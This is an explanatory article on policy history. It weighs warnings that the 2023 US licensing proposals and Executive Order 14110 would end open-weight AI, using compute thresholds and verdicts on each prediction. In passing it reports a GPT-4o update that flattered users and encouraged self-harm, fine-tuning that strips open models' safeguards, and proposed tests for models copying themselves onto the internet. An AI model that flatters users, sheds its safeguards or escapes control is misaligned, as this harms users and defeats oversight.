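# Predictions that safety regulation would kill open-source AI, and what actually happened

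## Why safety rules can threaten open releases, and how to score a prediction

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Since 2022, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have drafted safety rules for advanced AI, and open-source developers, investors and researchers have repeatedly warned that these rules would end open-weight releases. Some of the rules became law, some were amended along the way, and some were never enacted. Most of the warnings rest on the fact that developers cannot take weights back after publishing them.

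### What publishing the weights gives away

Developers can release a model to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for governments, lists seven levels. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At more open levels, users send requests through a chatbot or programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the company's computers. At levels more open than these, users can download the weights. At the most open level, the developer also releases the training data and code and places no restriction on use.

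"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". By the definition in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), a developer must also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model. Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, meets this definition. Meta's Llama doesn't, because Meta hasn't released the training code and the Llama 2 licence restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, as Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). Most of the warnings concern weights, whichever term the writer used. The distinction matters when a law exempts "open-source" models, because a restrictive licence can put a model outside the exemption.

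*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. More people get access, they can customise the model more deeply, and they can run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital or a bank keep its data in-house. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and can no longer see or moderate how people use it.

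*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025, only one of which the company could reverse. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it published in August. People came to download that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not change or withdraw their copies. Hosting sites can delist a model, but this stops only casual users, not determined ones. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral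 released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but it can also remove the model's refusals. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that tamper-resistance can at best make the process laborious. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users can trick them with crafted prompts and some companies sell fine-tuning access, but a company that hosts its model can respond the next day.

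### The case for limits

People who want limits on open weights start from these same facts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping weights open for less capable models and withholding them for the top tier. It argues that after a download, the question becomes whether anyone can control what others make of the model, rather than whether the model is safe.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The larger fear is that open models will help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.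 A capability whose use closed developers monitor today may therefore be available without any monitoring within a year.

Opponents reply that the right measure is marginal risk, which is the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models or a search engine already allow. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. In a July 2024 review for the US president, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Both findings are old and describe much weaker models than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a weakness of the marginal test, which is that a series of releases can together add a large risk even if each adds an acceptable one. Hedlin opposes a US ban for a different reason, arguing that most of the capable open models are already Chinese and that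 a ban would remove their US competition.

### Four burdens that fall harder on open releases

Most safety rules do not mention open models by name. Bommasani and colleagues argued that rules written for everyone can still produce "asymmetric compliance burdens". The burdens they and others describe fall into four types: approval before release, duties that a publisher of weights cannot perform, liability for derivatives, and fixed costs.

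The bluntest safety rule is licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a model until a government body approves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. After approving a hosted model, a regulator can monitor it, and the company can patch or withdraw it later. Approval of open weights is final, and it covers every version that strangers will later make from them. A cautious official will therefore want far more proof, and may decide that no proof is enough, so a licensing law can rule out open release without mentioning it.

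Some rules require a developer to shut a model down, monitor its users or make sure that its output carries a watermark. Kapoor and colleagues called duties over downstream use "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers. A company that hosts a model can add a watermark to each output before sending it. Someone running the weights at home can skip that step, and fine-tuning can remove a watermark built into the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. The burden of a rule on open developers depends almost entirely on which copies of the model it covers. A duty to be able to shut down the copies in the developer's own hands is a small burden, while the same duty over all copies makes lawful publication impossible. Much of the dispute over the shutdown clause in California's SB 1047 was about which of these duties it imposed.

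Liability for derivatives would let courts hold the original developer responsible for harm done with modified copies of its model, so an open developer would carry the risk of choices made by strangers. Bommasani and colleagues warned that this "could chill" open development. Closed companies, by contrast, had enough control over use that some promised their customers protection against copyright claims. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues instead that liability for harms a developer could have foreseen, or avoided with due care, rewards careful testing. That seems right, but its examples of due care include keeping the ability to limit harm after release, which an open developer has mostly given up. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) would exempt developers from liability for other people's illegal use, provided that the model as built does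 not encourage it.

Compliance also costs money, and much of the cost is fixed, so lawyers, audits and paperwork are a heavier burden for a five-person team than for a large company. Bommasani and colleagues observed that open developers are more likely to be short of resources, while the largest AI companies are mostly closed. Meta and Alibaba are exceptions. The burden falls on small teams because they are small, though many of them also publish their weights. The usual remedy is to exempt everyone below a certain amount of training compute.

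### Working out whether a rule covers a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its top tier, while the US reporting rule and the California texts set the threshold at 10^26. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour the measure partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. It also rises with the cost of training, so the rules apply mainly to developers who can afford to comply.

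A rule of thumb gives the number. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the computer runs the model forward once, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

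6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is therefore nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the US and California one. To reach 10^26 on the same data, Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters.

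DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, needs one adjustment. It is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of itself at a time: of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active on any given token, and only the active ones count towards N. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), so

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

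or a third of the EU line. Putting in all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and land the model on the wrong side of it.

These figures are estimates. Erben and colleagues report that this method differs by at most a factor of two from a count based on chips and running time, and neither model is within a factor of two of a threshold. But later rounds of training add to the total, and developers differ in which stages they report, a caveat that *Limite 1B* (2026) gives for its own comparison of models.

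DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and still matched or beat closed models such as GPT-4o. A developer can therefore publish a very capable model and stay below a compute threshold, which is a problem for regulators but some comfort to people who fear these thresholds. Comparing a model's training compute with a rule's threshold is also a quick way to check a warning about that rule. For example, a rule that applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP would not have covered even Llama 3.1 405B.

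### Three things people mean by "kill"

Predictions that a rule will kill open-source AI can refer to three quite different events.

A legal ban makes it unlawful to publish a model's weights, either by forbidding publication or by imposing a duty that nobody can perform on a published model. Anyone can check for a ban by reading the law's text on the day it appears. Withdrawal means that publishing stays lawful but a developer stops doing it, or excludes a country, because compliance costs too much or the legal risk looks too high. Checking for withdrawal requires evidence of what developers did and why.

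A chilling effect is harder to detect, because investors can fund fewer open projects, or a team can offer a model through an API instead of releasing its weights, without any public announcement. Detecting the effect would require a good estimate of how many open releases there would have been without the rule. That estimate is hard to make because developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights closed.

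People blur these meanings when they argue. Someone who predicted a ban may argue instead that the rule has a chilling effect once its text turns out to contain no ban. The fair way to score a warning is by what its author said at the time.

### Five verdicts and the evidence for each

| Verdict | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The rule as written would not have done what the warning said. | The text as it stood on the date of the warning, with its definitions, thresholds and exemptions |
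| Premature | The feared rule did not arrive when predicted, but someone has since proposed it or it remains possible. | The date or period in the warning, and a later proposal or an existing power to act |
| Deflected | A draft contained a provision that would have burdened open releases, and lawmakers removed, narrowed or blocked it after objections. | The provision itself, the amendment or veto, and objections that came before it |
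| Untested | The rule exists, but no open model has yet met the conditions that would show its effect. | The rule's start date and conditions, and a check of open releases against them |
| Borne out | A developer withheld, limited or withdrew an open release because of the rule. | A named release, and something that ties the decision to the rule |

A warning should be judged against the text as it stood at the time. If a critic attacked a bad clause in March and lawmakers removed it in August, the removal doesn't make the critic wrong, and the warning counts as deflected. A single warning can also get different verdicts for different clauses.

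"Deflected" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the outcome. The verdict requires an actual clause that would have burdened open releases. Even if that clause was changed after people objected, the order of events does not prove that the objections caused the change. "Premature" has a similar weakness, because almost any rule remains possible. A written bill is much better evidence for it than a change in political mood. "Untested" leaves open whether the warning was right, since it may still come true when the first open model reaches the rule's threshold.

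A company's own statement blaming regulation counts as evidence for "borne out", but it carries less weight because blaming a regulator is more comfortable than admitting that the model was weak or that the company would rather sell it. The claim is more credible if the company publishes the same weights everywhere except where the rule applies. Because "borne out" requires an identifiable release, it will miss most chilling effects, even real ones. A fall in funding after a law passes, or a survey in which developers report second thoughts, is worth knowing about but isn't enough for that verdict.

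## The 2023 proposals to license advanced AI

Between May 2023 and April 2024, the head of a company, a group of researchers, two senators and an advocacy group each proposed that US developers should need a government licence for the most advanced AI models. These proposals prompted many warnings that open-source AI was in danger. The warnings applied more to some proposals than to others, because the proposals differed considerably in how many models they would have covered.

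### Who would have needed a licence

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific reforms, and Altman proposed three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He said Congress should create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He also said models should have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and that independent experts should audit the results.

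Altman gave no figure for the licensing threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that an amount of training compute would be the easiest to use, but that he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He wanted lighter rules below the threshold, to avoid slowing down start-ups, researchers or open-source developers. He also wanted licensing to apply to the far more powerful systems he expected later, not to what models could do in 2023. Because his exemption depended only on how capable a model was, the developer of an open model above the threshold would also have needed a licence.

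Two months later, 24 researchers, including some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, worked out the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper described several ways to enforce safety standards, including voluntary certification, a regulator with the power to fine, and licensing. Under a licensing law, a company would need permission to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. It might also need permission to develop the model, because a model can be stolen before release and companies often use new models internally first. The researchers reserved licences for the highest-risk work, and thought that requiring them for the models of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

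They offered 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. Training a model with that much computation would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. Models below the threshold would get a blanket exemption, to spare small and academic developers. But they also saw a loophole, since someone could download an open model from below the threshold and train it further until the total passed 10^26 FLOP. As a possible remedy, they suggested "minimal requirements" for open-sourcing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, but did not specify them.

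A band extending two orders of magnitude below 10^26, to 10^24, would have included both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which were exempt from the licence itself. This suggestion, made in one sentence of an appendix, came closer to affecting real open releases than the licence did.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. On 8 September 2023 they published a framework for legislation, summarised by the legal news site Inside Privacy (2023). It proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. The framework applied to "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). That wording covered GPT-4, which was already on sale and which Altman and Anderljung's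 group had both wanted to exempt. It included no compute threshold and no exception for open models or small developers.

The fourth proposal was a draft law. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published its *Model Legislation* on 9 April 2024. It combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The emergency powers drew criticism. In a letter to *Reason* magazine, Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, told one critic that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

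### Howard's argument that a licence is a ban

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, saw *Frontier AI Regulation* before publication because its authors had agreed to let him look for weaknesses in it. On 10 July 2023 he published his critique as an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which remains the most complete argument that licensing would end open releases of frontier models.

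Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, has so many uses that nobody can guarantee it will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use it only through a narrow service, such as a chatbot that the developer controls. The developer of an open model could not offer the same guarantee, even if the model had exactly the same training as an approved closed one, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose. Howard concluded that the proposals were "incompatible with open source frontier models".

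The conclusion is sound if the law demands safety in every use, but Anderljung and colleagues had asked for something narrower. They wanted developers to assess whether a model posed severe risks to public safety, such as allowing a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They also wanted assessors to count only marginal risk, as defenders of open models do. They then sketched four possible results:

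| Result of the assessment | What the developer may do | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is very unlikely, even after others improve the model | Deploy with no extra restrictions | Release can go ahead |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | Keep weights from high-risk parties and monitor, perhaps for 12 months | Release has to wait |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Vet customers, limit fine-tuning and monitor use | Release is impossible |
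| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Do not deploy | Release is impossible |

The last column follows from what a publisher of weights can and cannot do. Howard was right about the bottom two rows but too sweeping about the top two. A regulator would probably seldom have placed a leading model in the top row, because the assessment had to allow for later improvements by other people, and with open weights those include fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought it might be prudent to hold back open release of potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". So for models above the line, the licence would often have had the effect Howard predicted.

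A licence required above 10^26 FLOP might have stopped open developers from publishing a frontier model in the future, but it would not have taken away any open model that people were using at the time. Howard judged that the best open models of July 2023 matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial models and fell short of GPT-4.

### Where the power would go

In the second half of his argument, Howard argued that people who hold a model's weights have more power than those who don't. They can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets only what the company chooses to offer. He predicted that if AI became extremely powerful, large companies and governments without access would spend the $100 million or so needed to train their own models, and others would steal models through bribery or blackmail. Criminals and the rich would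 then have access that the public lacked, and he expected a gap that wide to end in violence or in the subjection of whole societies.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that a licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that held licences. They proposed action against abuses of market dominance, government support for wide access to low-risk systems, and subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. These measures would lower prices and help new companies enter the market, but none would give outsiders access to the weights of a frontier model, which was Howard's main concern.

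Howard predicted catastrophe only if AI became by far the most powerful technology in history while a licensing law was in force. He allowed that AI progress might level off instead, in which case licensing would lead to "some regulatory capture" in a fairly valuable market, and he wrote that "we can live with it". No licensing law was passed, so his prediction cannot be tested.

Howard also doubted that a government could enforce the rule. Volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model, he argued, so an effective ban on unlicensed training would require monitoring personal computers. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, who had called such monitoring "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" in a separate paper. *Frontier AI Regulation* had assumed that frontier models would continue to need resources that few people have. If millions of people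 could build one, it said, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against dangerous uses. Howard admitted that pooling so many home computers would be hard to organise, and this argument is weaker than his others.

He wanted governments to regulate how AI is used instead of requiring licences. The law would punish people who misuse a model, companies would disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. Anderljung and colleagues supported safeguards like the last one, including screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, but thought they would leave some severe risks uncovered. Criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than hospitals or banks, and punishing someone after they have started a pandemic does little to limit the harm.

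Howard held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is a good argument against requiring a license to train a model, but a weaker argument for letting developers publish its weights, since publication determines who can use the model and the developer cannot reverse it. Howard replied that most people are not bad actors and that having many defenders with full access would be safer than having a few. That depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among the questions they could not settle.

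### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics of licensing thought this could happen if established companies supported rules that only they could afford to follow, or if officials relied so heavily on the companies' expertise that they adopted the companies' views.

At the hearing where Altman asked for licences, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a safety review before wide deployment, warned the senators about rules that "keep out the little players" because only big companies can bear the burden. Blumenthal agreed that lawmakers had to be careful about rules that help big companies grow and exclude competitors. Two months later, Howard made the charge more pointedly, noting that many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. He argued that people would have a strong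 incentive to capture a licensing board that had the final say over who may build the most powerful technology.

Accusations of regulatory capture grew louder in late October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting it, and predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and that lobbyists were using the fear of human extinction to argue for laws that would damage it. He thought licensing would crush innovation.

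Both men had identified a plausible mechanism, and Anderljung and colleagues accepted this. The defences that Anderljung and colleagues proposed were familiar from other industries, including waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw, rotation of staff, and advice from academics and civil society. These address the second kind of capture, in which officials come to depend on the industry. The exemption below 10^26 FLOP matters more for the first kind, in which the rule is too expensive for newcomers, because the other defences do less about it.

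The claim about motive is harder to judge. Altman told the senators that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that rules a company like his could handle might be too heavy for a smaller one. IBM, a much larger and older company, opposed a new agency at the same hearing. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of another Senate hearing, in May 2025, describes a notable shift in posture, with Altman and three other executives urging a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman now stressed that regulation must not slow down American AI. A company relying on licences to keep out rivals would hardly have argued for less regulation, unless it had decided that it could do better with no rules at all, so the record fits either explanation. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had interests at stake, as the best-known American publisher of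 open weights.

None of this affects whether the warnings were right. A licence can shut out small developers even if everyone who proposed it meant well.

LeCun and Ng also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published at the end of October. The statement accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that closed ones do too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It set out its values clearly but did not predict what a particular rule would do to open models, so later events cannot prove it right or wrong.

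LeCun and Ng came closer to making predictions. Each described what would happen if a certain kind of law passed, but neither gave a date or named a bill. Howard's is the only one of these claims that readers can check against a text, because he named the proposal and explained which feature of it would prevent open release.

### What became of the proposals

None of the four proposals reached a vote in Congress. The senators' framework got a hearing in September 2023 and, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, met with broad approval there. Brad Smith of Microsoft, Bill Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog all called it a good start. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed text by the end of the year, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that a bill was on its way, but none had appeared when the year ended. President Biden's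 executive order of October 2023 was milder than the proposals and required reports from developers instead of licences.

The Center for AI Policy offered its draft to any congressional office that wanted to use all or part of it, but no member introduced it. Late in 2024, five senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney introduced a different bill, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The center's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised it as the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight" of frontier AI. That is good evidence that neither the center's own draft nor the senators' framework had been introduced as a bill by then. Romney's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In April, the center published a successor to its draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which its staff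 now promoted for its testing requirements.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have had to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's weights. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day.

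The bill would have required developers to take part in testing before releasing a model, but not to obtain a licence. It set no score that a model had to reach, so an open developer could in principle have completed the tests and then published the weights. It would also have required the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that system could have been stricter. The bill had not reached a vote by the end of 2025.

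State lawmakers took another route. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in state laws and bills on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Developers can do this whether their model weights are open or closed.

### Verdict: premature

In July 2023 Howard wrote that access to open-source models was "at grave risk today". For US licensing, that was premature. No licensing law passed in 2023 or the two years after it, and no developer withheld an open model because of one. But Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill to put a federal condition on release, and by 2026 members of Congress were again proposing licences while the government was approving some models in practice. Howard's warning that the EU AI Act might effectively ban open foundation models has to be judged separately.

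It would be too harsh to call his central claim mistaken, because licensing on the terms of *Frontier AI Regulation* probably would have kept many frontier models closed. But the broader claim that licensing as such would have ended open-source AI was mistaken. Altman and Anderljung's group both proposed to leave less capable models largely alone, and in 2023 those included every open model. The senators' framework was the exception. Its wording could have covered an open model as capable as GPT-4, and several developers published such models within the following year or so.

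The warnings do not count as deflected either, because the senators never turned their framework into a draft that objections could have changed. Howard, LeCun and Ng may have helped make licensing unpopular, but a change of government and the industry's change of mind would explain the outcome just as well.

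## The US reporting rule for large models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about them, and it commissioned a study of models with published weights. Four days later, a group of investors, founders and researchers warned Biden in an open letter that the order could harm open-source AI. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

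### A duty to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the government can use to demand information from industry. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

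Under the order, a dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Officials would have struggled to apply the ability test, so the reporting requirement was based on computing power until Commerce wrote a technical definition.

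| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

Section 4.2 gave officials no power to block a release. A company could report that its model had done badly in safety tests and publish the weights the next day. In *AI #37*, a November 2023 issue of a weekly newsletter, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz joked that Meta could technically have complied by sending an email asking what safety tests were. Under a licensing law, a regulator can block a release just by not answering.

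People often confused the reporting rule with a requirement to test models or get them approved. The Press Herald said the order would lead to "testing and approval guidelines", and Mowshowitz thought the journalist Timothy Lee had mistaken a duty to report tests for a duty to run them.

Some of the questions were a poor fit for open developers. Companies had to report who possessed their models' weights, but once weights are published, anyone can have a copy. However, the order only required companies to describe their protections, not to have any. It also left unclear whether someone who fine-tuned a published model that was above the threshold would have to report too.

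Two other sections dealt more directly with open releases. Section 4.6 ordered a study of widely available model weights and asked about possible regulatory mechanisms. Section 4.4 told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither section restricted publication, but both invited officials to propose restrictions.

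### The letter to Biden

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) organised the letter of 3 November 2023. Three of the signatories were closely involved in releasing models. Yann LeCun was at Meta, Arthur Mensch ran Mistral, which had released its first open model in September, and Amjad Masad ran Replit, which had published small models for writing code. Marc Andreessen, economist Tyler Cowen and Shopify head Tobi Lütke also signed. The firm had money at stake, and a month later it led a large investment in Mistral.

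The signatories objected that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was so broad that it would cover small companies. They also objected, according to the summary in *AI #37*, that "potentially undue restrictions will be imposed on open source AI". They argued that such restrictions would harm cybersecurity, and that requiring developers to prove their models safe would leave a handful of big companies in control. They welcomed talks with the administration, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), a law journal article sympathetic to their concerns.

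Critics of open release often point out that AI models are black boxes, meaning nobody can fully explain how they arrive at an answer. The letter's signatories supported their case by claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This was false, as Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, and John Carmack, a programmer who had signed, both later admitted.

The complaint about the definition was better founded, because Commerce could set new technical conditions without a vote in Congress. A lower threshold might eventually have reached much smaller developers. But the interim threshold was far above the computation used to train any open model of the time. Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, was among the largest models with published weights, and it had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than 4% of the threshold. Mistral's and Replit's published models,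 with about seven billion and three billion parameters, were too small to meet even the broad definition.

Casado told the Press Herald that reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. That may be true, but a report costs little compared with a training run above 10^26 operations.

The stronger argument was about what might come next. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Axios also reported a wider concern that the order was the first step toward curbing open models. Some supporters of regulation expected a similar progression. Mowshowitz thought the reporting duties were easy to fulfil but expected stricter rules later, including real safety requirements. *Reactions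 to the Executive Order*, a collection of early responses, described the order as "a pile of reports" but called the compute threshold its most important part. Reporting would make any later regulation easier because the government would already know which models were above the threshold.

Some people who cared about openness were not alarmed. The essay *What the executive order means for openness in AI* noted that the order emphasized protecting the likely targets of misuse, such as computer networks, instead of trying to keep capable AI away from bad actors. Its writers had previously recommended this focus on protecting targets.

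a16z continued its campaign in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. The firm attacked the AI Safety and Security Board, a purely advisory body that the order had also created, for sending "the wrong signal" to start-ups that build on open models.

### The study of open weights

NTIA, which carried out the study, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. In its request, NTIA worried that fine-tuning was getting cheaper and that nobody monitors the use of open models, but it also asked about their benefits. Civil society groups joined investors in defending openness. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) warned that restrictions could forfeit substantial benefits. It had also joined Mozilla, other civil society groups and academics in a letter urging the Commerce Secretary to protect open AI.

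The report appeared on 30 July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict the ones then available. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, added "for now at least" to the headline. The qualifier was fair because NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting some future classes of weights if their risks sufficiently outweighed their benefits.

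NTIA's main reason for not recommending restrictions was the lack of evidence about marginal risk, but it also doubted that restrictions would work. People were making synthetic child abuse images and fake nudes with models far smaller than those the order's definition covered, so a rule aimed at large models would have missed one of the best-documented harms. NTIA also noted that if other countries kept publishing capable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software, so a ban might have been challenged in court.

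NTIA proposed monitoring in three stages. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and disclosure by developers, evaluate it against indicators of particular risks, and act if the evaluation justified it. NTIA listed restrictions on access among the possible actions. It also admitted that the report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, which weakens any claim that the study settled the question. Still, critics had suspected NTIA of preparing restrictions, and it declined to recommend them when given the chance.

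### The proposed rule and the end of the order

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. On 9 September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It would require companies to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions about security and testing.

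The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed its thresholds for models or clusters. Its draft left out the separate threshold for biological models and raised the network speed at which a cluster counted. The draft did not exempt open models, so an open developer planning a large enough training run would have had to report it. The developer could still have published the model, because the draft required no approval.

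The comment period closed in October, and the bureau never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Whether the order stopped a release

No developer is known to have delayed or dropped an open release because of the order. No open model published while the order was in force is known to have crossed the main threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a week before the NTIA report, came closest among well-known models.

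The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and at least one model exceeded it. In June 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. The largest took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. The company published the weights of only the smallest version, which it had trained without some data on viruses and toxins. The order did not forbid publishing the largest version. The company had a commercial reason to sell access to it, and is not known to have blamed the reporting rule for withholding it. Concern about biological misuse explains the company's precautions better than the rule does.

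In August 2025, the firm behind the letter still thought the order had done damage. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) refers to past "executive orders that chilled innovation". Some teams may well have become more cautious without saying so, but the open releases of 2024 give little sign of it.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued another rule that could have affected open weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 13 January 2025, mostly covered AI chip exports. But in many cases it would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

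Published weights were exempt. The bureau judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. US export law also generally exempts published information, since requiring a licence to export something anyone can download would achieve little.

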